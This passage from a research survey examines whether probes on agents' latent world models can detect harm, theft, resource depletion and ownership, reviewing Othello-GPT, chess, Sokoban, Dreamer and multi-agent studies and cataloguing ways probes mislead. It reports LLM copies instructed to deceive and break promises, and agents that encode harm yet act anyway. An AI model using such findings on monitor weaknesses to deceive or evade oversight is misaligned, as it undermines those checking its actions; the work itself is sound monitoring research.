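Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the MLP probe changed its answer. This left an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without an edit, and it worked equally well on boards that could never arise in legal play. Nanda and colleagues simply added the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer and got 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. These results are much better evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds than Zhang's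 test on IRIS, because they show whether the predictions changed in the right way and not just by how much.

Nanda and colleagues also probed for which discs had just flipped. They used the F1 score because most discs don't flip on a given move, and F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the flips and raises few false alarms. The probe scored 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per case. A flip changes who possesses a disc, and it is one of the few events that researchers have both decoded and shown to be used by the model.

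Othello-GPT can't predict legal moves reliably without tracking whose disc is whose, so its training objective rewards this tracking at almost every move. In the orchard, tracking a change of possession may help the network much less.

According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a smaller, one-layer version of Othello-GPT made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its activations. The network didn't use that information to choose its moves, but a four-layer version did.

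Even the full network may not always rely on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it has simpler shortcuts for positions with few empty squares. Edits to the board representation still worked this late in the game, so the network seems to use it as well. An orchard agent might also rely on an encoding of its neighbours' injuries in some situations and on a shortcut, such as "keep away from everyone", in others.

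### Choosing labels for the orchard

The Othello results show how easily a researcher could wrongly conclude that a network doesn't encode ownership. If a single network controls both Red and Blue, and encodes each basket as "mine" or "theirs" relative to whichever player is acting, a linear probe for "belongs to Red" would fail for the same reason as the probe for black discs, even though the network encodes who owns each basket.

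With three or more agents, "theirs" no longer identifies the owner. An agent that only defends its own fruit might not distinguish a neighbour's basket from one that nobody owns, since neither is "mine". A probe for "mine" could then score perfectly even if the latent state contained nothing to distinguish theft from picking up abandoned fruit. We would need separate probes for "mine", "a neighbour's" and "nobody's", and for "I hurt someone" and "someone hurt me".

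The best label for a probe may describe a group of objects rather than an individual one. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions until it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. A solver needs this information to determine which digits can still go in an empty cell.

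Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited the network's activations to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in that cell's row, column and box. This changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases. By analogy, an orchard agent might encode whether each patch of trees can still regrow rather than how many apples are left overall.

They fitted their probes at the start of each puzzle, when the grid was mostly empty, and the probes' yes-or-no answers got worse as the grid filled up. The probes still scored digits that were present higher than digits that were absent, so the information was still there and only the threshold between yes and no was out of date. A depletion probe fitted on a full orchard might likewise need a new threshold as the trees thin out.

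When researchers try several labels, one may do well by luck or for a trivial reason. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined Othello-GPT using a baseline that receives who placed each disc and how long ago, but does not work out which discs have flipped. The baseline got 80% of squares right on the black/white labels. The linear black/white probe got only 74%, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks flips.

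On the mine/yours labels, the linear probe got 99% and the baseline 81%. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the probe achieves:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

The ceiling is 100% here, because the moves determine the board. With unrounded scores, $U$ is 92%, so the network seems to track captures. A similar baseline for ownership would use who picked each apple but not any later gift, sale or theft. If a probe for the current owner did no better than this baseline, it might only be detecting who picked each apple.

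*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the Othello test with seven families of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats a square and its colour as distinct concepts, where earlier work fitted a separate probe to each square. A probe of this kind might separate a basket's identity from its owner's, and perhaps identify the owner of a basket that wasn't in its training data.

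### Goals and plans

Several studies have found game-playing agents that encode where they are going or what they will do next. A probe needs such encodings to detect a harmful action in advance, which makes the action easier to prevent.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Some channels of its network track the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, which could redirect the agent to some locations but not all. When the substituted activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been during training. Its behaviour therefore depended on both the encoded location of the cheese and a learned tendency to go to the top right.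 An edit to an orchard agent's encoding of a neighbour could fail in the same way if the neighbour had nearly always stood in one place during training.

Some of the best evidence that game-playing agents represent plans comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in the style of AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network, which picks a move without tree search. They used puzzles that Leela solved, each with a single best line of play and hard to solve without thinking ahead. They then applied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another and measures the effect on the output. Patching had an unusually large effect at the squares where later moves of the winning line would land. The network therefore encodes moves it hasn't made yet and uses them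 to choose the next one.

Since they selected positions where look-ahead was likely, we can't tell from their results how often Leela relies on it. They also note that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead varies a lot with the position. The network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

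An agent can also look ahead correctly and still not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden in puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets". According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An orchard agent could likewise encode that its next step will injure a neighbour and take the step anyway.

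In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC, a model-free agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck permanently, much as a patch of apple trees is lost once somebody takes its last apple. The researchers probed the agent for concepts relevant to planning, observed plans forming in its activations, and changed its behaviour by intervening on those plans. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation. The agent's planning resembles a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal in parallel.

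An agent can represent what it is about to do without having a separate world model, as DRC does. But it may represent a plan without representing the plan's consequences for others. For example, a probe might read from an orchard agent's latent state that the agent will step left and then forward, while nothing in that state encodes that the second step will injure someone. A researcher could discover the injury by running the planned steps in the simulator, but the information about harm would then come from the simulator, not the agent.

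Plans may also be too short to reveal depletion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a recurrent Sokoban network that plans by marking the boxes' future paths in certain channels. The network's kernels, the small grids of weights it applies at every square, extend these paths step by step. On a 40-by-40 level, much larger than usual, the plan faded before it got beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. An orchard can take hundreds of steps to collapse. If an agent encodes the collapse at all, a probe may be more likely to find it in whatever the network uses to estimate long-run value than in a plan.

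## Do agents represent other agents, shared resources and possessions?

A latent state can be used to predict harm or theft only if it encodes other agents and their possessions as well as the agent's own next moves. Stepping forward does harm only if somebody is standing there, and picking up an apple is theft only if it belongs to somebody else.

No published study seems to have trained a probe to predict harm, depletion or ownership from the latent state of a recurrent world model. The closest experiments cover other agents' goals, teammates' actions, pollution, carried items and behaviour that a group punishes. Most give the network this information as an input or a training target, so they can't show whether a world model would learn it otherwise.

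### Other agents' goals

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) tests whether an agent's network encodes where its partners are heading. Three agents move around a flat arena with three landmarks and do best when each landmark has an agent close to it and no agents collide. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and its partners, but not which landmark a partner will choose. The agents have no memory or world model, only a policy network with two hidden layers.

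After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. For each step, they fitted a linear probe to one agent's activations to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering. Probes of the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Probes of the second layer were less accurate, presumably because that layer has more to do with choosing an action. Probes of the network's outputs performed roughly at chance.

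It isn't clear how much of this counts as detecting a goal. The probes beat chance even at the first step, before the partners had done anything to reveal their goals. An agent that starts next to a landmark will often end up there, and a network can encode the distances between agents and landmarks without encoding goals. Accuracy rose during the episode, but so would the accuracy of always picking the landmark nearest to the partner, a baseline that Matiisen and colleagues don't report.

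They do compare the hidden layers with the raw observation. In the introduction they write that a linear probe can't decode partners' goals from the observation, but in the results they claim only that the first hidden layer did "numerically better". That layer can't contain more information than the observation it comes from. It may just put facts about distance into a form that a linear probe can use.

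With the standard training method, the probes scored much higher for the trivial reason that each agent had developed a favourite landmark. The first number in each cell below is how often the agent covered that landmark in episodes where the team covered all three. The second is how often the team succeeded when two scripted agents occupied the other landmarks.

| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
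|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

Agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of these episodes, so a probe that always predicts "landmark 3" is nearly perfect regardless of the activations. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, and the 50–70% comes from agents trained this way. Tests with the scripted partners also showed that the original agents responded little to what others were doing. When only landmark 1 was free, agent 3 completed the task just 5% of the time.

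The same thing could easily happen with ownership. If Red nearly always fills the basket by the east gate, a probe could predict that basket's owner from its location, even if the latent state held no information about who filled it. Assigning baskets to agents at random in every episode would remove this shortcut.

### World models with teammates

Several researchers have designed world models for teams of agents, but they have mostly evaluated these models by game scores. The training objectives are therefore the best guide to what the latent states contain.

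*CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) gives each agent a DreamerV3 world model and lets the models of nearby agents exchange messages through a graph neural network. The heads that predict rewards and episode endings also use these messages, but the head that reconstructs the observation doesn't.

The closest thing to a read-out is CoDreamer's test in a toy game with four agents. Each agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and has to guess a target that depends 30% on its own number and 70% on its neighbours' numbers, which it can't see. CoDreamer's prediction heads were much more accurate than those of Dreamer agents that couldn't communicate, so its world model must have had information about the neighbours' numbers, which it got from messages. If we found Blue's injury in the latent state of such an agent, it might be there only because Blue's own world model had sent that information.

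Toledo and Prorok replaced each agent's reward in the Melting Pot games with the sum of all agents' rewards. This can train a world model to encode injuries that it could otherwise leave out. In the earlier example of the injured bystander, our agent's value was 10 whether or not the bystander was hurt. If the bystander also picks one apple per step until an injury stops it, summed rewards make the value 20 while it is healthy and 10 once it is hurt, so a model can no longer merge the two situations without getting the value wrong. However, the model only needs to encode the lost apples, and the team loses just as many when the bystander sits down to rest.

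Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a teammate predictor to a transformer world model. It reads the agent's history of latent states and outputs a probability for each action that each teammate might be taking. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{team}} = -\sum_i \log \hat{p}\big(a^i_t \mid \text{sg}(z_{0:t})\big)$$

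where $a^i_t$ is what teammate $i$ actually did. The stop-gradient prevents this loss from changing the latent states. Deihim and colleagues included it because teammates' actions can be noisy, but it also makes the predictor work much like a built-in probe, since it has to extract its answers from latent states that other losses have shaped.

The paper reports how the predictor affects the agents' scores, but not how often it is right. Without the predictor, the win rates in two StarCraft battles fell from 65% and 74% to zero. Scores fell by 11% and 13% in two Melting Pot games, and rose slightly in a cooperative version of Pong. The drop in StarCraft suggests that the predictions carried information there, although we can't tell how much.

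The counterfactual label for harm can depend on teammates' actions, as in the collision where a third agent was about to ram the same neighbour. A model that predicts the third agent's next action encodes one of the facts needed to assign this label, even if it encodes nothing about how badly anyone is hurt.

Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes going further and splitting the stochastic part of Dreamer's latent state in two:

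$$z_t = [\,z_t^{\text{env}},\; z_t^{\text{team}}\,]$$

One decoder would reconstruct the observation from the environment part, and another would predict a teammate's next action from the teammate part. The paper is a proposal with no experiments, so nobody has decoded anything from this model yet.

The design is useful for probing because it suggests where to look for social facts, but the proposed losses don't guarantee a clean split. Teammates appear in the observation, so the environment part has to encode them too, and a visible injury would probably end up there. Predicting a collision would require both parts, the environment part for where a teammate is standing and the other part for where it is about to go. It would make sense to probe each part separately and then both together. Leroy-Stone suggests checking the split first in the family of simple environments that includes Matiisen's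 landmark task, and then in Melting Pot.

### Resources and carried items

The most relevant evidence on shared resources and carried items comes from agents whose designer told them what to represent. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trains "concept bottleneck" policies in three Melting Pot games. The network first turns its observation $o$ into estimates $\hat{c}$ of a list of human-readable concepts, then chooses an action from those estimates alone:

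$$\hat{c} = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid \hat{c}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_j \mathcal{L}_j(c_j, \hat{c}_j)$$

The simulator supplies the true concepts $c$ during training, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on accurate estimates relative to reward. The policy takes only these estimates as input, so Grupen can test whether an agent uses a concept by overwriting the agent's estimate of it and measuring how much reward the team loses.

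In Collaborative Cooking, agents put tomatoes in pots and deliver the soup. Some pairs learned to divide the work, while others worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen. Overwriting everything an agent estimated about its partner ruined the performance of a pair that divided the work but didn't affect a pair that worked separately. When Grupen overwrote one concept at a time, only overwriting the partner's orientation lowered performance. Replacing it with orientations the agents had met in play gave consistent results, so the drop wasn't just a reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

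Grupen then trained new agents without the orientation concept, and they relied on whether their partner was carrying soup. This is the closest result to possession in any of these experiments, because an agent's actions depended on an encoded fact about what its partner was holding. But holding something isn't the same as owning it, and a probe for "Blue is carrying an apple" would return the same result whether Blue had picked the apple or stolen it.

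In Clean Up, Grupen overwrote each agent's concepts one at a time and linked the edits that had similar effects on everyone's rewards. One of the strongest links was between agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of which way agent 4 was facing. According to Grupen, agent 4 regularly left its patch to clean the river, which made apples grow, and agent 1 used both cues to decide when to move in and eat them. A link shows only that two edits had similar effects, so this explanation also relies on watching the agents play.

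If the account is right, agent 1 encoded information relevant to depletion and used it to exploit the agent that was preventing depletion. Finding such information in a latent state therefore wouldn't imply that the agent avoids doing damage. It also wouldn't show that the agent predicts depletion, since the nearest patch of pollution is weak evidence of whether the apple supply will collapse.

In Capture the Flag, Grupen used the same method to identify roles. One red agent depended on its estimates of itself, its home flag and the blue attacker, which fits a defender. Its teammate depended on its estimates of both flags and all the other agents, which fits an attacker. These agents distinguish "our flag" from "their flag", but each flag's team is fixed in advance. They don't have to remember how a flag was acquired, whereas our orchard agent would for a basket of apples.

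The experiments did not test what these policies would learn without the concept labels, and Grupen leaves memory to future work. They therefore resemble the maze study in which the probe's loss trained the world model. They show that agents can act on such facts once a designer has trained the network to represent them.

In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) drop the labels and add memory. Each agent compresses a recurrent state into a small set of concept slots, on which the value of each action depends. Training encourages the slots to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation and, when combined across agents, the full game state.

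In principle, a slot could learn to represent "this belongs to somebody else", because the recurrent state can carry the necessary history. But researchers would still have to work out what each slot means after training, and checking whether one tracks ownership would require the same ownership labels as an ordinary probe.

Changing what an agent observes is another way to test whether it uses information about a resource. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, did this with a planner that shares out resources rather than an agent that harvests them. People in a simulated network choose whether to contribute to local pools, the pools grow, and the planner divides each pool among its members. Anyone whose stock falls below a minimum can't contribute, and remains unable to if they receive nothing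 from the pools.

Oin and colleagues multiplied the resource level that the planner saw for one person by various factors, leaving the real contributions and pools unchanged. This changed how unequally the planner divided the pool. Two fixed rules, equal shares and shares in proportion to contributions, still gave the same division. When they approximated the planner as a mixture of simple rules, it moved towards equal shares where resources were low.

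This is good evidence that the planner uses the resource level, but the level is already one of the numbers in its input. The experiment doesn't show how the network encodes the level, or whether the planner anticipates anyone running out. The equivalent test for our orchard agent would be to edit the frame so that the trees look bare and see whether the agent picks more slowly. Editing an encoded apple count in the latent state would be more informative, because it would show whether that encoding affects what the agent does.

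### Norms

Ownership also depends on a norm, and hardly any of these agents have to learn one. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces the exception, an agent designed for games in which players can punish each other with a beam.

Whenever one player is in range to punish another, a public record stores what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished the other player. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of the behaviour the agent sees. The agents also have a built-in motivation to punish what the group punishes. In two games that required collective action, groups of these agents free-rode less and earned more.

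The classifier's output depends on the group as well as the act. Taking apples from a basket might be punished in an orchard where fruit belongs to the picker, but not in one where all fruit is common property. Researchers could therefore use sanctions to label ownership without choosing a norm themselves. They would count taking an apple as theft if the other agents reliably punish it. But an onlooker that doesn't punish the taker counts as approving, even if it was only busy picking apples.

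Vinitsky and colleagues also make their agents change colour according to what they have recently done, so the classifier needs only the current view. They compare this to seeing chocolate all over a child's face and inferring that the child stole a cookie. A stolen apple usually looks like any other apple, so a classifier for theft would need memory as well.

Some norms don't protect anyone. Vinitsky and colleagues mention "silly rules", which are neither directly harmful nor helpful. They cite related work by Köster and colleagues, in which a hand-written classifier of approved behaviour could help agents learn to enforce and follow rules.

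A silly rule would be a useful control for an ownership probe. Suppose the agents punish anyone who picks from the northernmost tree, even though its apples are like any others. Breaking the rule injures nobody and doesn't deplete the orchard any faster, so a probe that predicts violations can't be relying on harm or depletion. It might still be detecting danger to our agent, because punishment reduces its reward. To rule this out, we would also have to test the probe on violations by neighbours, which don't put our agent at risk.

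### What about language models?

Researchers have come closer to probing for moral wrongs in language models, but a successful probe there is weak evidence that a similar probe would work on Dreamer. A language model is trained on text about promises, theft and cruelty before it plays any game, while a world model trained from scratch on pixels has to form any such concept from frames and rewards.

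Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, probed Gemma-3-12B for broken promises. Copies of the model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The copies could send each other messages, and some had instructions to deceive. The game reversed each move with 10% probability, so a player who promised to cooperate and then defected might have done so by accident.

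The probe, a logistic regression on activations two-thirds of the way through the network, separated deliberate from accidental defections with an AUC of 1.00. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random case of one class above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) A classifier given facts from the prompt, such as the player's instructions and the running defection rates, reached 0.76, and one given the messages reached 0.65.

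The perfect score is limited evidence that the probe detects broken promises, partly because only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents. The probe also reads the activations at the point where the model declares its move. Both classes contain a promise and differ only in the move the model chose, so the probe may be detecting the choice to defect rather than the broken promise. A better test would include rounds where the model defects without having made a promise. If the probe responds just as strongly to those rounds, it is detecting defection in general. Similarly, a theft probe in the orchard shouldn't respond when our agent takes apples from its own basket with the same movements.

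Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had the model play a text version of Clean Up, though their probing results come from the prisoner's dilemma. Four players each choose to harvest or clean. Waste rises by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so at least two players must clean to stop it building up. Deceptive players promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. This game would suit a depletion probe well because the prompt only explains the pollution in words and lists what each player did. The model would have to use the record of who cleaned to work out how close the apples are to failing.

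## What does a successful linear probe show?

Suppose somebody runs the missing experiment by training a Dreamer agent in an orchard where players also carry a beam like the one in Clean Up, except that this one reduces the health of anyone it hits. They then fit a linear probe to the latent state to predict whether a neighbour gets hurt at each step. On held-out data, the probe flags 95% of the harmful steps and only 5% of the harmless ones. The probe could achieve this score in several ways even if the world model doesn't represent harm.

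### The answer may already be in the input

The first check is to fit the same probe to the raw observations, because the beam is a bright yellow line across the frame and a weighted sum of pixels can measure how much yellow a frame contains. If the probe scores 95% there too, the result shows as little about the world model as the near-perfect scores for the paddle in Breakout did.

Garg ran this kind of check on probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94–98% accurate, and a classifier that only counted short sequences of words or letters in the conversation was 92–98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents its users.

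If a probe does better on the latent state than on the pixels, the network has made harm easier to decode, but training may not be the reason. A recurrent network with random weights also mixes pixels and carries traces of earlier frames, so it might preserve the flash of a beam for several steps. Fitting the probe to an untrained copy of the world model tests for this, as in the Memory Maze experiments. For facts about the past, the pixel probe should get several recent frames, or the comparison with a recurrent state isn't fair.

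### The probe may have learned the task itself

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task on top of almost any input that tells the cases apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They define

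$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe's extra 0.1 points are no reason to think that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly, since that probe can memorise nearly anything. The linear probe also memorises a fair amount. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

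A control task for the orchard needs something that recurs in training and test data, as words do. Map squares would work, so we could pick some at random, label every step on them "harmful", and test how well the probe learns these labels. If it does about as well as on real harm, then in the real task it may only have memorised which squares are dangerous.

A harm probe could also beat chance by reading only the time step, if collisions cluster late in an episode, when few trees still have fruit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem, because its target was more common early in a chain of reasoning than late. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in the chain, which preserves the effect of position and breaks every other link between state and label. All 50 of its main probes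 beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one language model and 0.26 in another. We could likewise shuffle harm labels among states at the same time step in different episodes.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider shuffle all the labels at once, which is a weaker test. Even a huge probe can then do no better than chance on held-out data, so the control doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise.

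### Harm or the beam?

Suppose a beam is visible in 95% of the harmful steps, because most injuries come from beams, and in 5% of the harmless ones, because some shots miss. A probe that detects only the beam would then get the same scores as ours. To test whether ours detects only the beam, we can script agents to collide without firing and to fire at empty ground.

| Test set | Harmful steps with a beam | Harmless steps with a beam | Beam detector's balanced accuracy |
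|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Beams unrelated to harm | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only beamless collisions and missed shots | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A true harm detector would score about 95% on all three sets. Many real probes would probably score somewhere in between, because they put some weight on both harm and the beam. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the latent state encodes the concept perfectly and using that feature doesn't improve accuracy.

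Suppose one coordinate, $p$, encodes harm as +3 for a severe injury, +1 for a mild one, −1 for a near miss and −3 if nobody was close. Another, $b$, is +1 if there is a beam and −1 if not. In the training data, beams cause all the mild injuries, and collisions without a beam cause the severe ones. The near misses involve no beam, and the remaining beams hit empty ground with nobody close.

A probe that reads $p$ alone and one that reads $p + b$ both make no mistakes, but the closest cases lie at a distance of 1 from the first probe's boundary and $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the second's. Standard training methods produce the probe with the wider margin, $p + b$, which gives the beam as much weight as the harm. (Logistic regression approaches this probe on separable data if trained for long enough without a penalty.) A mild injury without a beam then scores $1 - 1 = 0$, which is on the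 boundary, although the latent state encodes the injury clearly.

A probe can also succeed when tested on a different kind of case. In another of Garg's comparisons, researchers had probed a language model for whether statements are true, training the probe on comparisons of numbers and testing it on Spanish–English translations. The probe reached 97%, while a classifier that relied on the wording fell to 49%, which is chance. The equivalent for harm would be to train a probe on beams and test it on collisions.

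Depletion correlates with time, because the number of apples tends to fall as an episode goes on, and this correlation is harder to remove by scripting the episodes. Any coordinate that drifts over time will correlate with depletion, whatever causes the drift. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where, according to *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, a slowly changing quantity can appear to be encoded in brain recordings simply because the recordings also change slowly.

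One solution, used in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, is to pair the neural activity from one session with the behaviour from another, in 1,000 random ways, and check whether the true pairing predicts behaviour better. For the orchard, we would pair one episode's latent states with another episode's apple counts. If the mismatched counts fit almost as well, the probe is mostly tracking how much time has passed in the episode.

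### Leakage between training and test

Leakage occurs when a model gets information about the test cases during training that it shouldn't have. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models seemed to do far better than logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

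Ownership probes would be especially vulnerable to leakage between training and test data. Suppose each episode has its own arrangement of trees, and the basket belongs to the same agent throughout. If frames from one episode appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can memorise whether each arrangement goes with Red or Blue. A linear probe with 1,536 inputs has enough weights to do this for hundreds of episodes. It could score nearly 100% on a random split of frames and 50% on new episodes, even if the latent states held no information about who filled the basket. A control task would reveal the problem, because the probe would do just as well if we gave each episode a random owner.

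How much a random split matters depends on the label. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel, drew 4,000 frames from a dataset, fitted a probe to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The probe recovered the agent's position with an $R^2$ of 0.998. Since the agent is visible in every frame, the result would probably hold under a stricter split.

Testing a probe on separate episodes may not be enough either. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, fitted probes to a robot-control model to detect the steps just before it fails. They used separate runs for fitting and testing, but the runs shared tasks, starting states and a random seed. They therefore describe the result as telling those steps apart from others in retrospect, not as predicting failure in new episodes.

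Counterfactual labels for harm create the same risk, because the researcher produces them by replaying the game from a saved moment with a different action, so the two versions are identical up to that point. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) addresses this by grouping the data into families, each containing its own starting points and all the actions tried from them. It assigns each whole family to either training or testing, and computes error bars over families rather than steps. By that standard, a hundred harmful steps from a dozen collisions in a dozen episodes are closer to twelve pieces of evidence than to a hundred.

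### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a probe that passes all these tests can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. If harm occurs in 1% of steps, the share of our probe's alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

Of 10,000 steps, 100 are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless steps, so only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

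The probe's balanced accuracy is 95% however rare harm is, so it doesn't show what share of the alarms are real. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless steps is even more misleading, because 95% of the alarms on it would be real. It is better to report the share of alarms that are real, measured at the rate of harm in actual play.

Mahato and Ren's best probe illustrates the gap. Its AUC was 0.972, which looks close to perfect. The area under its precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged steps are real, was only 0.352. With the alarm threshold they chose, the probe raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode even when nothing obscured the robot's view. (Some of these may have been justified, because the robot failed in 43 of 100 such episodes in their main test.)

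### Decodable but not used

A world model could encode harm and never use it. To test for this, we can remove the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe with weights $w$ for some property, then removed the part of each hidden state $s$ that lies along $w$:

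$$s' = s - \frac{w^\top s}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the same label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, compared with 94% accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Constant guess | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
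|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe detected the starts of phrases fairly accurately, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it only in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected performance.

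The random removals in the last column are needed because any large edit can damage a network. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the edited network and retrained its last stage. If performance recovers, the missing property probably explains the drop. An orchard experiment would need both controls, and should check whether the predicted frames, the predicted rewards or the actor's choices change. It would also have to repeat the removal at every step, since the next frame may show the injured neighbour again.

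The method's reliability depends on the probe. If we remove the direction of the probe that reads $p + b$ from the latent state, a mild injury caused by a beam, at $(1, 1)$, moves to $(0, 0)$, which erases both the harm and the beam. A mild injury without a beam, at $(1, -1)$, doesn't move, so the harm remains. An agent that dodges beams would now play worse, and we might wrongly conclude that it had been using information about harm. Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing can occur in the first removal, and that repeating the removal enough times can destroy everything in the latent state.

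Over-removal is also a problem in practice. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. For a finer set of parts of speech, the original method had to remove 765 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. Word accuracy fell to 15%, but removing as many random directions cut it to 5%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses the property. The same thing happened with grammatical relations.

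They recommend two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average state in that class and the average of the others. LEACE needs more computation but provably removes all linearly decodable information about the property. On the finer parts of speech, these methods reduced word accuracy to 65% and 71%, while the matching random removals left it at 94%. This is much clearer evidence that the model uses the property.

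Neither method would solve the beam problem, because harmful and harmless steps also differ, on average, in whether there is a beam. The researcher has to separate harm from beams in the data before removing anything. Both methods leave nonlinear encodings in place, so if nothing changes after a removal, the agent may still be using nonlinearly encoded information about harm.

Like edits that remove a property from the latent state, edits that push the state towards a different value need to be compared with random edits. Zhang's test on IRIS lacked this comparison. The edits to the Sokoban agent's plans were more convincing because they changed what the agent did.

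### Equal probe scores, unequal plans

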